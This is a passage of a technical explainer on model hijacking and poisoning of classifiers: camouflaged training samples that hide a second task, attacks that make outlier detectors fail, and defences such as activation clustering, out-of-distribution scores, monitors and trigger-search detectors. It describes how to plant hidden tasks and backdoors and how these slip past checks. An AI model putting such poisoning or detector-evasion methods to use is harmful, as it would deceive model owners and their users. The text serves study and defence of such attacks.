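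| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | aeroplane | automobile | bird | cat | deer | dog | frog | horse | ship | truck |

The attacker adds pictures of 0 labelled "aeroplane", pictures of 1 labelled "automobile", and so on, and the owner trains the network as usual. Later the attacker submits a picture of a 7. The classifier returns "horse", which looks like any other horse prediction in the owner's log. The attacker looks up "horse" in the table and finds that it stands for 7.

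A clean classifier would be useless for this, because if the attacker draws up the table at random, the label the classifier returns has a 10% chance of standing for the right digit.

An earlier method hid a task without adding any pictures from outside the classifier's domain. In *Training Set Camouflage* (2018), Sen, Alfeld and colleagues searched a collection of apple and orange photographs for a subset that would teach a simple classifier to tell women from men. The fruit pictures were unaltered and correctly labeled. The sender and the recipient only had to agree on which fruit stood for which sex. But Sen and colleagues wanted to hide the task from an inspector, and did not need the classifier to remain accurate on fruit.

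Salem and colleagues do need the original task to survive. They set four requirements for a successful hijacking:

1. The hijacked model performs its original task about as well as a clean model, or better.
2. The attacker camouflages the added samples so that they resemble the owner's data.
3. The model classifies camouflaged samples correctly for the hidden task.
4. The model does much worse, close to random guessing, on samples of the hidden task without camouflage.

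The last requirement protects the attacker if the owner tries ordinary digits. The hijacked networks classified these correctly only about 10% of the time, so the attacker has to alter every query, whereas a latent-class attacker can show the model an ordinary cat.

### How the camouflage works

To disguise the samples, the attacker trains a separate network, the Camouflager. It takes a sample of the hidden task, $x_h$, and a cover picture that resembles the owner's data, $x_o$. Two encoders turn these into compact lists of numbers, and a decoder builds a new picture, $x_c$, from both lists. Training lowers the sum of two losses:

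$$\lVert x_c - x_o \rVert + \lVert F(x_c) - F(x_h) \rVert$$

The first is the visual loss, which adds up the pixel-by-pixel differences between the new picture and the cover. The second is the semantic loss, which compares features that a function $F$ computes from each picture. Salem and colleagues used the second-to-last layer of MobileNetV2, a publicly available image network, as $F$ because the attacker may know nothing about the owner's network.

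The Camouflager could minimise the visual loss alone by returning the cover picture, or the semantic loss alone by returning the digit. With both losses, it produces something like a picture of a bird, with some odd artefacts, whose features are close to those of a 7. The owner's network, a ResNet-18, can learn to respond to those features even though the attacker designed them on a different network.

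This works less well when the two tasks use similar pictures. The researchers then subtract a third term, $\lVert F(x_c) - F(x_o) \rVert$, which rewards the Camouflager for moving the features away from those of the cover. When they hid a face task in a CIFAR-10 classifier, the extra term raised the success rate from 65.7% to 73.7%.

The camouflage hides the digit but doesn't change its label, so a 7 disguised as a bird must still be labelled "horse". If the attacker pairs digits and covers at random, about nine in ten of the added pictures will have a visibly wrong label. In the main experiment, the researchers added 40,000 camouflaged pictures to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, so with random pairing roughly 36,000 of the 90,000 would look mislabelled.

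Disguising every 7 as a horse wouldn't solve this, because the network could answer "horse" from the picture's appearance without learning anything about 7s. The attacker also couldn't choose the right cover when querying the network later, because they wouldn't yet know which digit the picture shows. In *Vera Verto*, Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024) suggest using cover pictures so ambiguous that a person couldn't confidently label them.

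Camouflage also makes the two kinds of mislabelling harder to tell apart. The disguised 7 is an open-set sample by origin, because CIFAR-10 has no digit classes. But a person looking through the folder would see a bird labelled as a horse, which is closed-set mislabelling.

### What the hidden tasks scored

Salem and colleagues tried digits, CIFAR-10 and faces as hidden tasks. The face task sorts celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection by whether the person wears heavy makeup, has a slightly open mouth, and is smiling. The three yes-or-no answers combine into eight classes.

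The table compares the score on each hidden task with chance and with the score of a ResNet-18 trained for that task alone. The ResNet-18 score for digits comes from *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024), and the others come from Salem and colleagues' clean models.

| Hidden task | Owner's task | Success on hidden task | Chance | Dedicated model | Change in owner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
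| Digits | CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 10% | 99.2% | −0.5 points |
| Digits | CelebA | 99.5% | 10% | 99.2% | +1.2 points |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 12.5% | 80.4% | −3.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.8% | 10% | 89.7% | +3.8 points |

The 12.5% baseline assumes eight equally common classes. CelebA's classes are very uneven, so always guessing the most common one would be more accurate. With CIFAR-10 as the hidden task, the accuracy is 58.6% in the paper's introduction but 56.8% in its detailed results. By either figure, the hidden classifier is more than 30 percentage points less accurate than one trained openly.

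Digits are an easy task, and hiding them had almost no effect on the owner's accuracy. Accuracy on the face task came within seven points of a dedicated model's, but the owner's accuracy fell by 3.8 points, which a careful owner might notice. The owner's accuracy on CelebA rose in both experiments. Salem and colleagues think the additional data kept the network from fitting its training set too closely.

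The paper does not explain how a CelebA classifier with eight labels could score 99.5% at recognizing digits. With only eight possible answers, it could get at most 80% right if all ten digits were equally common in the test. The score means that either the network had spare outputs or the researchers used only some of the digits.

In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, camouflaged pictures made up about 44% of the whole training set, compared with 10% for the mislabelled images in the latent-class experiments. For digits, 10,000 camouflaged pictures, or 17% of the set, worked as well as 40,000. For the face task, halving the number of camouflaged pictures to 20,000 lowered the success rate to 63.2%.

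### More classes than labels

Salem and colleagues say the hidden task cannot have more classes than the owner's. One label out of ten carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information, while distinguishing 43 traffic signs takes $\log_2 43 \approx 5.4$ bits. Two labels carry 6.6 bits, so in principle the attacker could distinguish the signs by querying the classifier twice.

The researchers tried submitting each picture twice. The first answer gives a group of classes. The attacker then adds a coloured square that stands for that group and submits the picture again, and the second answer gives the class within the group. With this method, the success rate fell below 30%.

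CAMH avoids the limit by using the classifier's scores instead of its label. If $f$ computes $C_1$ scores for the owner's task, the attacker keeps a private extra layer $h$ that converts them into $C_2$ scores for the hidden one:

$$x \;\to\; f(x) \in \mathbb{R}^{C_1} \;\to\; h(f(x)) \in \mathbb{R}^{C_2}$$

Ten precise numbers can hold far more information than one of ten labels, so $C_2$ can be larger than $C_1$. The attacker also adds the same noise pattern to every query, tuned during training to make the hidden task easier.

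He and colleagues trained a classifier for ten digits to also perform a hidden task, recognizing the 43 types of sign in a German traffic-sign collection. On the signs, the classifier, a ResNet-18, reached over 60% of the accuracy of a model trained only on them. That model scored 92.7%, so the classifier identified signs correctly at least 55% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. In most of their other pairs of tasks, accuracy on the hidden task was over 85% of that of a model trained only on that task.

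This attacker needs much more power than a poisoner. He and colleagues assume someone who controls the whole training process, such as a contractor or a person who uploads finished models to a public site, and who can later see the classifier's scores. With such control, the extra layer and the noise add little if the two tasks have the same number of classes. When the researchers hid a house-number task in a digit classifier, training on both datasets without either technique reached 92.2% of a dedicated model's accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the full method.

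Zhang and colleagues removed a different restriction, that both tasks must use images. Their network, the Blender, mixes the features of a sentence into a cover image. With 5,000 such images, they hid two text tasks in image classifiers. One sorts Chinese news articles into five subjects with 94% to 95% accuracy, about one percentage point below a dedicated text model. The other predicts the star rating of an English review with 65% to 68% accuracy, up to four points below a dedicated model, where chance is 20%. The hidden task still cannot have more classes than the owner's task.

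### A second task that nobody planted

Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *SnatchML*, get a second task out of a classifier without poisoning it. The attacker needs one reference picture $r_i$ for each class of the new task. The classifier processes each of these and the query $x$, and the attacker picks the class whose reference gives the most similar output:

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\min_i \; \delta\big(\zeta(r_i), \zeta(x)\big)$$

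Here $\zeta$ stands for the classifier's scores or its internal features, and $\delta$ is a distance measure. There can be more classes than labels.

Researchers used networks trained to recognise emotions to identify people. Among 40 people, none of whom were in the training data, two of the four networks picked the right person over 60% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. Some of this success may have little to do with the emotion training. The researchers suggest that a large network also acts somewhat like a random projection, which scrambles pictures but keeps similar ones close together.

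They suspect that oversized networks are to blame, because such networks have the capacity to learn more than their task requires. Zhang and colleagues had a similar idea about poisoned classifiers and tested it on a simple network that reached only 53% accuracy on the owner's task. They expected the hijacking to fail, but it worked well. Spare capacity therefore does not seem necessary for a planted task, though it may still matter for one that nobody planted.

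### Fifty images per class

The most recent version of the attack targets people who train on distilled datasets. Dataset distillation compresses a large image collection into a few synthetic images per class, which saves training time. In *Osmosis Distillation*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who publishes a distilled dataset with a second task hidden in it.

They blend the two tasks with losses like Salem and colleagues'. They then cut the results into patches, join the four best into each new image, and adjust the images so that a network trained on them develops much as it would if trained on the full blended set. Each image gets a soft label, which is a list of probabilities instead of a single class, so an inspector probably wouldn't find a plainly wrong label.

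With 50 images per class, the hidden task succeeded over 96% of the time when it had ten classes and over 64% when it had a hundred. Accuracy on the owner's task stayed within 1.52 points of a model trained on clean condensed data, but that is a low standard. On CIFAR-10, the hijacked ResNet-18 scored about 68%, while He and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 88% on the full dataset. Victims might mix in real images to improve accuracy, but the hidden task weakened sharply only when real images made up more than 70% of the data.

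Shi and colleagues describe dedicated defences against hijacking as "currently absent". They tried a training method that limits each sample's influence and adds noise, but settings strict enough to stop the hidden task also ruined the owner's task. Earlier defences also harmed the owner's task. Salem and colleagues passed every picture through a network that removes noise, which cut the success rate for hidden digits to 11.1% but lowered accuracy on the owner's task by 37 points. Against CAMH, a similar filter harmed the owner's task more than the hidden one. Accuracy on traffic signs fell from 90.8% to 35.7%, while accuracy on the hidden house-number task was still 69.8%.

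Ghorbel and colleagues proposed two defences against their own attack. One shrinks the network until it has little capacity for anything beyond its declared task. The other trains the network to perform badly at a particular second task, which helps only if the owner can guess which task the attacker will want.

### Whether the owner would get the blame

Salem and colleagues worry most about responsibility. Their example is an image classifier hijacked to recognise faces in pornographic films, which makes the classifier's owner appear to offer an illegal service. In the version by He and colleagues, a company unknowingly deploys a hijacked model that it downloaded or paid someone else to train.

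It would be hard to frame an owner this way. The service's records show an innocent-looking picture and the answer "horse". Only somebody with the table of labels can tell what the answer meant, and only somebody with the Camouflager can produce more such queries. An accuser would have to present both, and having them would suggest that an outsider had planted the task. The limit on labels also makes framing harder, since a classifier with ten labels could distinguish at most ten performers. Still, a public accusation could harm a company long before anyone examined the evidence.

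Zhang and colleagues argue that even poor performance on an unethical task could make a model's owner accountable, and that one successful case might be enough. They cite no law or court case. Ghorbel and colleagues' results also make this standard unworkable. If an emotion recogniser trained on clean data can identify people, its owner would be responsible for an ability nobody built into it, as would many other owners. The model's declared purpose and the owner's knowledge of how it was used seem more relevant than what it can be made to do.

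Ghorbel and colleagues also describe the reverse case, which seems more plausible. A company or public authority buys an emotion recogniser from a trusted supplier and secretly uses it on camera footage to track members of a minority. If asked, it can point to the supplier's clean training data. No outsider has to poison anything, and anyone inspecting the model would find only the emotion recogniser that the supplier sold.

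### Whether free computing is worth stealing

The other claimed harm is parasitic computing, in which the attacker runs a private task on a free public service at the owner's expense. Salem and colleagues quote 2021 prices of $0.11 to $2.44 an hour for hosting a model with Google in Europe. At those prices, running a model all year would cost about $960 to $21,000.

The classifiers in these experiments are not worth that much trouble to an attacker. A ResNet-18 can run on an ordinary laptop, and many trained models are free to download. The attacker has to build a Camouflager, poison the right dataset and wait for the owner to deploy the model, and the owner can replace the model at any time.

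The attacker also has to do some computing for every query, because the picture must go through the Camouflager first. Judging by the layer sizes in the paper, the Camouflager has about 580,000 weights, roughly a twentieth as many as a ResNet-18. A network of that size could learn to read digits by itself.

The case for stealing is even weaker with text. Before building the Blender, Zhang and colleagues train the language model BERT on the hidden task. They then remove its last layer, use the rest to process each sentence, and send the resulting image to the hijacked classifier. If they had kept the last layer, BERT could have classified the sentence directly, without the victim. They point out that an attacker can reuse one Blender for several victims and tasks. This reduces the training needed for each one, but the attacker still has to run BERT for every query.

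Parasitic computing would make more sense if the owner's model were very expensive to run, the hidden task needed most of its power, and the disguise took little computation. According to He and colleagues, other researchers extended hijacking to text-generation models in 2023, and some of those cost far more to run than an image classifier. The image experiments give little indication of whether hijacking such models would save enough to be worth the effort.

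## Filtering training data and rejecting unfamiliar inputs

The makers of a classifier can search its training data for samples that don't belong and remove them. They can also have the trained classifier reject inputs that look unfamiliar. Researchers developed both defenses before anyone described the latent-class attack, and both have trouble with an undeclared class that always carries the same wrong label.

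### Grouping samples by the network's response

Activation clustering looks for groups of suspicious samples. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, designed it to find trigger backdoors. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who poisoned face recognition.) An activation is the number that one unit of a network computes for a given input. The method has six steps:

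1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training sample through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the class scores.
3. Sort the samples by label, and treat each label separately.
4. Compress each sample's activations to ten numbers, because distances are less informative when the lists are very long.
5. Split the samples under each label into two groups with k-means. This program picks two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats.
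6. Decide whether either group is poison.

In one test, the researchers added a pattern to the corner of some handwritten digits and labelled each as the next digit up. When a tenth of each class was poisoned, the groups separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with only 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

K-means returns two groups even when a class is clean, so whether the method works depends on its last step. Chen and colleagues propose three tests for that step but did not try any of them on an undeclared class.

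The simplest test compares the sizes of the groups. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while the poison formed a smaller group. But in the latent-class experiment on CIFAR-10, the latent class made up half of its target class, so a perfect separation would give two equal groups and the class would look clean under this test.

Another test measures how far apart the groups are. If $a$ is a sample's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the other group, its silhouette score is

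$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The average score was at most 0.11 for clean classes and at least 0.15 for most poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the poison can be separated from the clean data because it resembles the class it came from, which the network has to distinguish from the target class. A network trained on cats labelled "dog" does not need to tell cats from dogs.

They also merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class, which is closer to the case of cats in a "dog" folder. The three digits were much less distinct from each other than from the poison, and the clean merged class had a silhouette score of 0.11, no higher than that of some ordinary classes. However, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found clear clusters inside merged CIFAR-10 classes. The cats would probably form their own group, but it might not be distinct enough to fail this test.

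The researchers preferred a third test, in which they removed one group, trained a new network without it, and used that network to label the removed samples. If $l$ of the samples got their original label and $p$ got the most common other label, the score was $l/p$. Poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean groups at least 3.5, so a threshold of 1 separated them.

None of the classifier's labels is correct for a removed group of cats. Suppose a network trained without cats labels 60% of them "dog", 25% "horse" and 15% "sheep". If an attacker had labelled 1,000 cats "dog", the score is 600/250 = 2.4, and the group passes as legitimate. If the attacker had labelled them "sheep", the score is 150/600 = 0.25, and the test catches them. The test therefore fails when the latent class resembles the target class. Dogs that an attacker labels "cat" in CIFAR-10 should pass easily, since Wan and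 colleagues' network labelled nearly all dogs "cat" without any poisoning.

Even when the test works, it would misidentify the source class of the cats labelled "sheep" as dogs. Chen and colleagues suggest relabelling a poisoned group with its source class and continuing to train. On handwritten digits, this took 14 passes through the data, compared with 80 for training from scratch. Here it would teach the classifier to call cats dogs, so the owner should delete the cats instead.

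### What a separate group can be

A group can also be distinct for harmless reasons. The "dog" folder might split into puppies and adults, or into pictures taken on grass and on straw. The "warning" class in Chen and colleagues' traffic-sign data contained signs for pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and road dips. Yang and colleagues note that the existence of a cluster does not show that it is a meaningful class or that somebody mislabelled it.

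A person therefore has to inspect the images. Chen and colleagues combine small copies of all the images in a group into a mosaic, and in their example a mosaic labelled "speed limit" plainly consists of stop signs with sticky notes on them. A mosaic of cats in the "dog" folder would be just as obvious, so this visual inspection is the most promising part of the method against a latent class.

A group of wolves would be harder to judge, because the judgment depends on whether the makers declared "dog" to include wolves. If the data lack the information that distinguishes the undeclared class, as with Zhang and colleagues' lung cancer patients, there may be no separate group to inspect.

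All of this requires the training data. A company that buys a finished classifier may never see that data, because the supplier treats it as proprietary. Yang and colleagues add that people who adapt large pretrained models often don't know what data the models were trained on. A clean collection of dogs, horses and sheep can't replace the training data, because it contains no cats to cluster. The buyer could cluster the inputs the classifier receives in use, but cats would form a group only after many of them had passed through the gate. Apart from those inputs, the buyer has only the model to examine.

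### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection leaves the training data alone and checks each input as it arrives. Its simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the most likely class:

$$s(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

The system rejects $x$ if $s(x)$ is below a threshold. This relies on networks being less confident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019), networks trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.99 on images from the ten classes and 0.53 on images from elsewhere.

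As the first section showed, softmax hides the overall level of the class scores. The energy score, which other researchers introduced in 2020, keeps that information:

$$E(x) = \log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

It is always a little above the highest class score, and the system rejects inputs for which it is low. (Some papers put a minus sign in front and reject high values.) An invented example shows how the two scores work in the stable yard:

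| Picture | Scores for dog, horse, sheep | Top probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 9, 2, 1 | 99.9% | 9.0 |
| Wheelbarrow | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 51% | 2.2 |
| Fox | 2, −3, −4 | 99.1% | 2.0 |
| Cat, after training on cats labelled "dog" | 8, 2, 1 | 99.7% | 8.0 |

With a threshold of 90%, the softmax rule rejects only the wheelbarrow. With a threshold of 5, the energy rule rejects the wheelbarrow and the fox, which looks more like a dog than like a horse or sheep, but not much like a dog. Both rules accept the cat.

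### A class for "none of these"

The makers can also add the extra class mentioned in the first section and train it on outside images. If $u$ is such an image, its loss is

$$-\log p_{K+1}(u)$$

where $K+1$ is the label "none of these". The system rejects an input when this label wins.

A related method, outlier exposure, keeps the original $K$ labels and trains the network to give them equal probability for outside images. The maximum softmax probability then better separates declared inputs from outside ones. *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021) reports that, in CIFAR-10 networks trained with 40% noisy labels, outlier exposure raised the ROC AUC from 0.56 to 0.91 for photographed house numbers and from 0.49 to 0.95 for pictures of textures. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random declared input a higher score than a random outside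 one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

An extra class does not help with cats unless the makers collect examples of them. Even then, the new labels compete with the "dog" labels already in the training data. Suppose the data contain 5,000 cats labelled "dog" and 500 labelled "none of these", and the network cannot tell the two sets apart. By the rule for mixed labels in the section on accidents, training moves the probability of "none of these" towards 500/5,500, or about 9%, so the network still labels a new cat "dog". If there were only 50 poisoned cats, the probability would move towards 500/550, or about 91%. A reject class could therefore defeat a small amount of poison, provided the makers guess which kind of input was poisoned.

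Wang, Tondi and Barni (2024), in *BOSC*, use a backdoor to reject unfamiliar inputs. Their classifier identifies which type of image generator produced a picture. They give each declared class its own trigger, a faint cartoon, and train the network to return an extra label when a picture carries the trigger of its own class. To check a new picture, the system adds each trigger in turn and rejects the picture if none produces the expected response. They report better results than earlier methods. But if cats were in the "dog" folder, the makers would add the "dog" trigger to some of those cats too, and the network would learn to return the extra label for them, so the system would accept cats.

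### The absorbed class is familiar

All these scores measure how much an input differs from the training data, or at least how uncertain the network's prediction is. A latent class was in the training data, and the cross-entropy loss trained the network to classify its examples confidently. The network is therefore likely to give a new cat a high probability for "dog".

The argument is slightly weaker for the energy score. The loss for a sample with label $y$ is $E(x) - z_y$, which does not change when every class score rises by the same amount. Training therefore raises the probability of "dog" for each cat without directly fixing the cat's energy. But training doesn't directly fix the energy of the dogs either, and the detector treats dogs as normal.

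The claim that an absorbed class gets past these detectors is an inference, because Yang and colleagues measured which label the latent-class images received but did not run an out-of-distribution detector on them. The face-recognition experiment with five copies of one photograph offers some direct support. An attack counted as successful only if the target label had a probability above 85%, and every attack met that condition, so a softmax threshold of 85% would have stopped none of them. This support is limited because the test images were near-copies of the poison.

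In *NGC*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2021) gave half of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and added 20,000 outside images. They trained networks on this data with the noise filter DivideMix, then tested three standard detectors, including maximum softmax probability, on outside images from the same collections as the added ones. The AUCs were between 0.64 and 0.78, depending on the detector and the source of the outside images.

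Those are poor results, but they don't isolate the effect of the outside images, because half the declared images had random labels too and the comparison doesn't include a network trained without the outside images. The outside images also came from many classes. With CIFAR-100 as the declared data, two of the three detectors did better, with AUCs from 0.86 to 0.91.

Wu and colleagues' own method reached 0.90 to 0.94 on CIFAR-10. It links each training image to its nearest neighbours, discards images with uncertain labels, and keeps only the largest connected group under each label. It then averages each group's features and rejects new inputs that are too far from every average. If a few hundred cat images formed a separate group in the "dog" folder, the method would drop them and average only the dogs, so it might reject new cats. If the folder held as many cats as dogs, the method could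 just as easily keep the cats and drop the dogs.

Other work confirms that noisy labels weaken rejection in general. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 detectors on classifiers trained with noisy labels. The detectors did not separate images from outside the declared domain well from images inside it that the classifier got wrong. According to *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025), most methods for training on noisy labels do not solve this because they correct the predicted probabilities for data like the training set, whereas detection needs features that set outside inputs apart.

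### Poisoning the detector itself

An attacker can also target the boundary between declared and outside inputs. *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) presents BATOD, an attack that makes a classifier confident about outside inputs and unsure about declared ones. BATOD uses two kinds of trigger, both faint patterns that the attacker computes on a substitute network.

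In-triggers make inputs from outside the declared domain look as if they belong to it. The attacker is assumed to have no real images from outside the domain, so they heavily distort images from inside it, for example by warping or blurring them. They then add a pattern that pushes the substitute network towards a chosen class, and label the result as that class. The victim's network learns to confidently assign that class to images with the pattern, even when they otherwise look like they come from outside the domain.

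Out-triggers do the reverse, lowering the network's confidence on ordinary pictures. The attacker adds a different pattern to an ordinary picture and puts the result into the training set $K$ times, once under each label. Training on these evenly split labels pushes the predicted probabilities towards $1/K$ each whenever the pattern is present.

The attacker controls 10% of the training data. If they replace all of it with triggered images, as the construction describes, the poisoning rate is 10/90, or about 11.1%, the same as in the latent-class experiment on CIFAR-10. After training, a separate program guesses whether each test picture is declared or outside, and the attacker adds the matching trigger. These are the AUCs of a softmax detector:

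| Declared data | Outside data | Without triggers | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, common street objects | rare street objects | 0.841 | 0.023 |
| PubFig, 25 celebrities | 25 other celebrities | 0.979 | 0.027 |
| ADNI, brain scans without impairment | scans with impairment | 0.953 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 | other image collections | 0.903 | 0.073 |
| CIFAR-100 | other image collections | 0.905 | 0.093 |

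An AUC of 0.073 is far worse than guessing, because the detector ranks the outside picture above the declared one in about 93% of pairs. BadNets, a conventional trigger backdoor, lowered the AUC on CIFAR-10 only to 0.603. Seven backdoor defences did not restore the detector, and the highest AUC after any of them was 0.158 on CIFAR-10.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. With in-triggers alone, the AUC on Cityscapes is 0.198 in one table and 0.025 in another, so it is unclear how much each kind of trigger contributes. The overall effect is large in every table.

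BATOD shows that poisoned training data can defeat a rejection score. But the attack needs a trigger pattern on every test picture. Without the trigger, the detector still rejects most outside images, so the attack would not help an unaltered picture of a cat get accepted. Because the detector's AUC is high without triggers, an engineer who tests it on ordinary pictures will see nothing wrong, much as an accuracy test on declared classes misses a latent class.

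### Catching errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues argue that the whole approach aims at the wrong target. A monitor, the program that decides whether to use a classifier's answer, exists to stop wrong answers. Whether the input was unfamiliar matters only as a clue. If $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$, the ideal monitor for a classifier $f$ is

$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(x) = \Omega(x) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

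where 1 means "reject". Unlike the boundary of a distribution, this definition leaves no borderline cases once the true answer is settled.

They tested how much difference this makes by simulating a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using the known source of each image. They paired each of three declared datasets with nine kinds of outside data and ran two networks on every pairing. When the outside images showed new classes, the classifier was wrong about every image the detector rejected, since no label could be right. But in most of these cases the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also mislabels some images from the declared dataset. When the outside images showed altered conditions, such as blur, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

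Under either definition, an ideal monitor would reject a cat at the stable gate, because the cat is outside the list of classes and "dog" is a wrong answer. Such a monitor is hard to build because nobody has $\Omega$. Guérin and colleagues assume that the training labels are correct, and they fit the monitor to the training data as examples of safe inputs.

They improve on this by leaving out training images that the classifier gets wrong. Their ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and many of these were outliers. One of their monitors, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest box around the features of each class and rejects anything outside it. Leaving out the misclassified images made the boxes tighter and raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

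With a latent class, this rule helps the attacker. A training cat labelled "dog" counts as misclassified only if the network outputs something other than "dog", so the rule removes the cats on which the attack failed and keeps those on which it succeeded. Suppose one feature runs from 2 to 5 for dogs and from 7 to 8 for the cats that remain. The box for "dog" then runs from 2 to 8, and a new cat at 7.5 is inside it. Separate boxes for separate clusters would be tighter, but one of them would still contain the cats.

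A test set split off from the same collection would also hide the fault. If it contains cats labelled "dog", a monitor that rejects them appears to be discarding correct answers. Guérin and colleagues recommend including outside images in the test, which would expose the problem if somebody chose cats and recorded that every label for them is wrong.

The makers could instead fit the monitor to a small set of hand-checked images. The box for "dog" would then end near 5, and the cat at 7.5 would be outside it. This works only if the network still gives cats and dogs different features, and a small set makes the boxes too tight. With 30 checked dogs, a new dog has a 2/31 chance, about 6.5%, of falling outside the box on any one feature, because it would have to be the lowest or highest of the 31. With 20 independent features, the monitor would reject about 74% of real dogs. Real features are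 not independent, and a looser boundary would reject fewer dogs, but it would also be closer to the cats. Thousands of checked images per class would allow a more precise boundary, but makers who had that many could train the classifier itself on them.

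## Searching a finished model for an undeclared class

Someone who buys the stable-yard classifier usually gets the network's weights but not the pictures the supplier used to train it. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, describe several users in this position, such as a company that paid a contractor to do the training, a phone owner whose app contains a classifier, and an organisation that still relies on an old system after losing the training data. Xiang and colleagues assume that such a user can independently collect some correctly labelled examples. For instance, if two collections of dog-breed pictures exist, the supplier may have trained on one, and the buyer can test with the other.

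Suppose the buyer has 30 checked pictures each of dogs, horses and sheep. None of them shows a cat, but the buyer can use the model's weights to calculate how a small change to any pixel would change each class score. A program can start from an arbitrary image, change every pixel slightly in the direction that best serves some goal, and repeat this many times. Detectors that search this way differ mainly in the goal and in which results they count as suspicious.

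### The smallest patch that changes every label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that searches for the trigger itself. For each label $t$, it looks for one small patch that makes the network return $t$ for nearly every clean image. The patch consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values from 0 to 1 set how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta$$

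The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x'), t) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

over the clean images. The first term is the cross-entropy loss for label $t$, and the sum in the second is the size of the patch. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images.

This gives one patch size per label, and an unusually small one suggests a trigger. The method scores each size by dividing its distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. A label is suspect if its patch is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. Suppose the sizes for nine labels are 12, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median is 95 and the median distance is 10, so the smallest patch scores 83/14.8, or about 5.6.

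Wang and colleagues tried this on six networks with backdoors and on clean versions of them. Every network with a backdoor scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. In the digit classifier, the real trigger covered 16 pixels, and the recovered patch had a size of 12.

The method works because a trigger guarantees that a small patch exists. If 16 white pixels turn any picture into a "dog", the search needs a patch no bigger than that. Training on cats labelled "dog" doesn't guarantee a small patch. To use what the network learned from those cats to turn a horse into a "dog", the patch would have to paint much of a cat over the horse. This may be slightly easier than in a clean model, where the patch would have to paint a dog. If the smallest patch in the example had a size of 70 instead of 12, its score would be 1.7, and the model would pass.

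Wang and colleagues did not design the method for such cases. They define a backdoor as a response that occurs only when somebody adds a trigger, and they count a photograph of Obama labelled "Bill Gates" as ordinary poisoning. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) similarly wrote that existing detectors missed backdoors affecting only one or a few specific inputs, because the detectors depended on reconstructing a trigger or its strong features.

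### The largest margin

A patch is only one way to mark an image. An attacker can also blend a faint pattern over the whole picture or warp it slightly, and a search for a small patch may then find nothing. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, therefore examine the class scores instead. (They are a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse.) Let $g_k(x)$ be the score of class $k$ for input $x$, which earlier sections wrote as $z_k$. For each class $c$, MM-BD searches for the input with the largest margin over the runner-up:

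$$r_c = \max_x \left[ g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x) \right]$$

The search starts from 30 random images, so it needs no clean pictures, and it keeps the best result. The same trigger recurs throughout poisoned data, while pictures of real dogs, for example, vary in breed, pose and lighting. The network therefore overfits to the trigger, so the trigger raises the target class's score and lowers all the others.

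A linear classifier, with $g_k(x) = w_k \cdot x$, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the trained classifier gets every training sample right by a margin of at least $\tau$. A clean sheep $x$ then satisfies the first line below, and the same sheep with a trigger $v$ added and the label "dog" satisfies the second:

$$g_{\text{sheep}}(x) - g_{\text{dog}}(x) \geq \tau$$

$$g_{\text{dog}}(x + v) - g_{\text{sheep}}(x + v) \geq \tau$$

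Adding the two gives

$$g_{\text{dog}}(v) - g_{\text{sheep}}(v) \geq 2\tau$$

The trigger alone must therefore favour "dog" by twice the margin guaranteed for an ordinary sample, because it has to outweigh the sheep features in the picture. Cats labelled "dog" have no such competing label to outweigh, since no training sample labels a cat as anything else. The classifier only has to favour "dog" by $\tau$ for these cats, as it does for any dog. The derivation therefore gives no reason to expect an unusually large margin for a class trained to include cats.

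To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, MM-BD fits a probability distribution $F_0$ to the other classes' margins and computes

$$p = 1 - F_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

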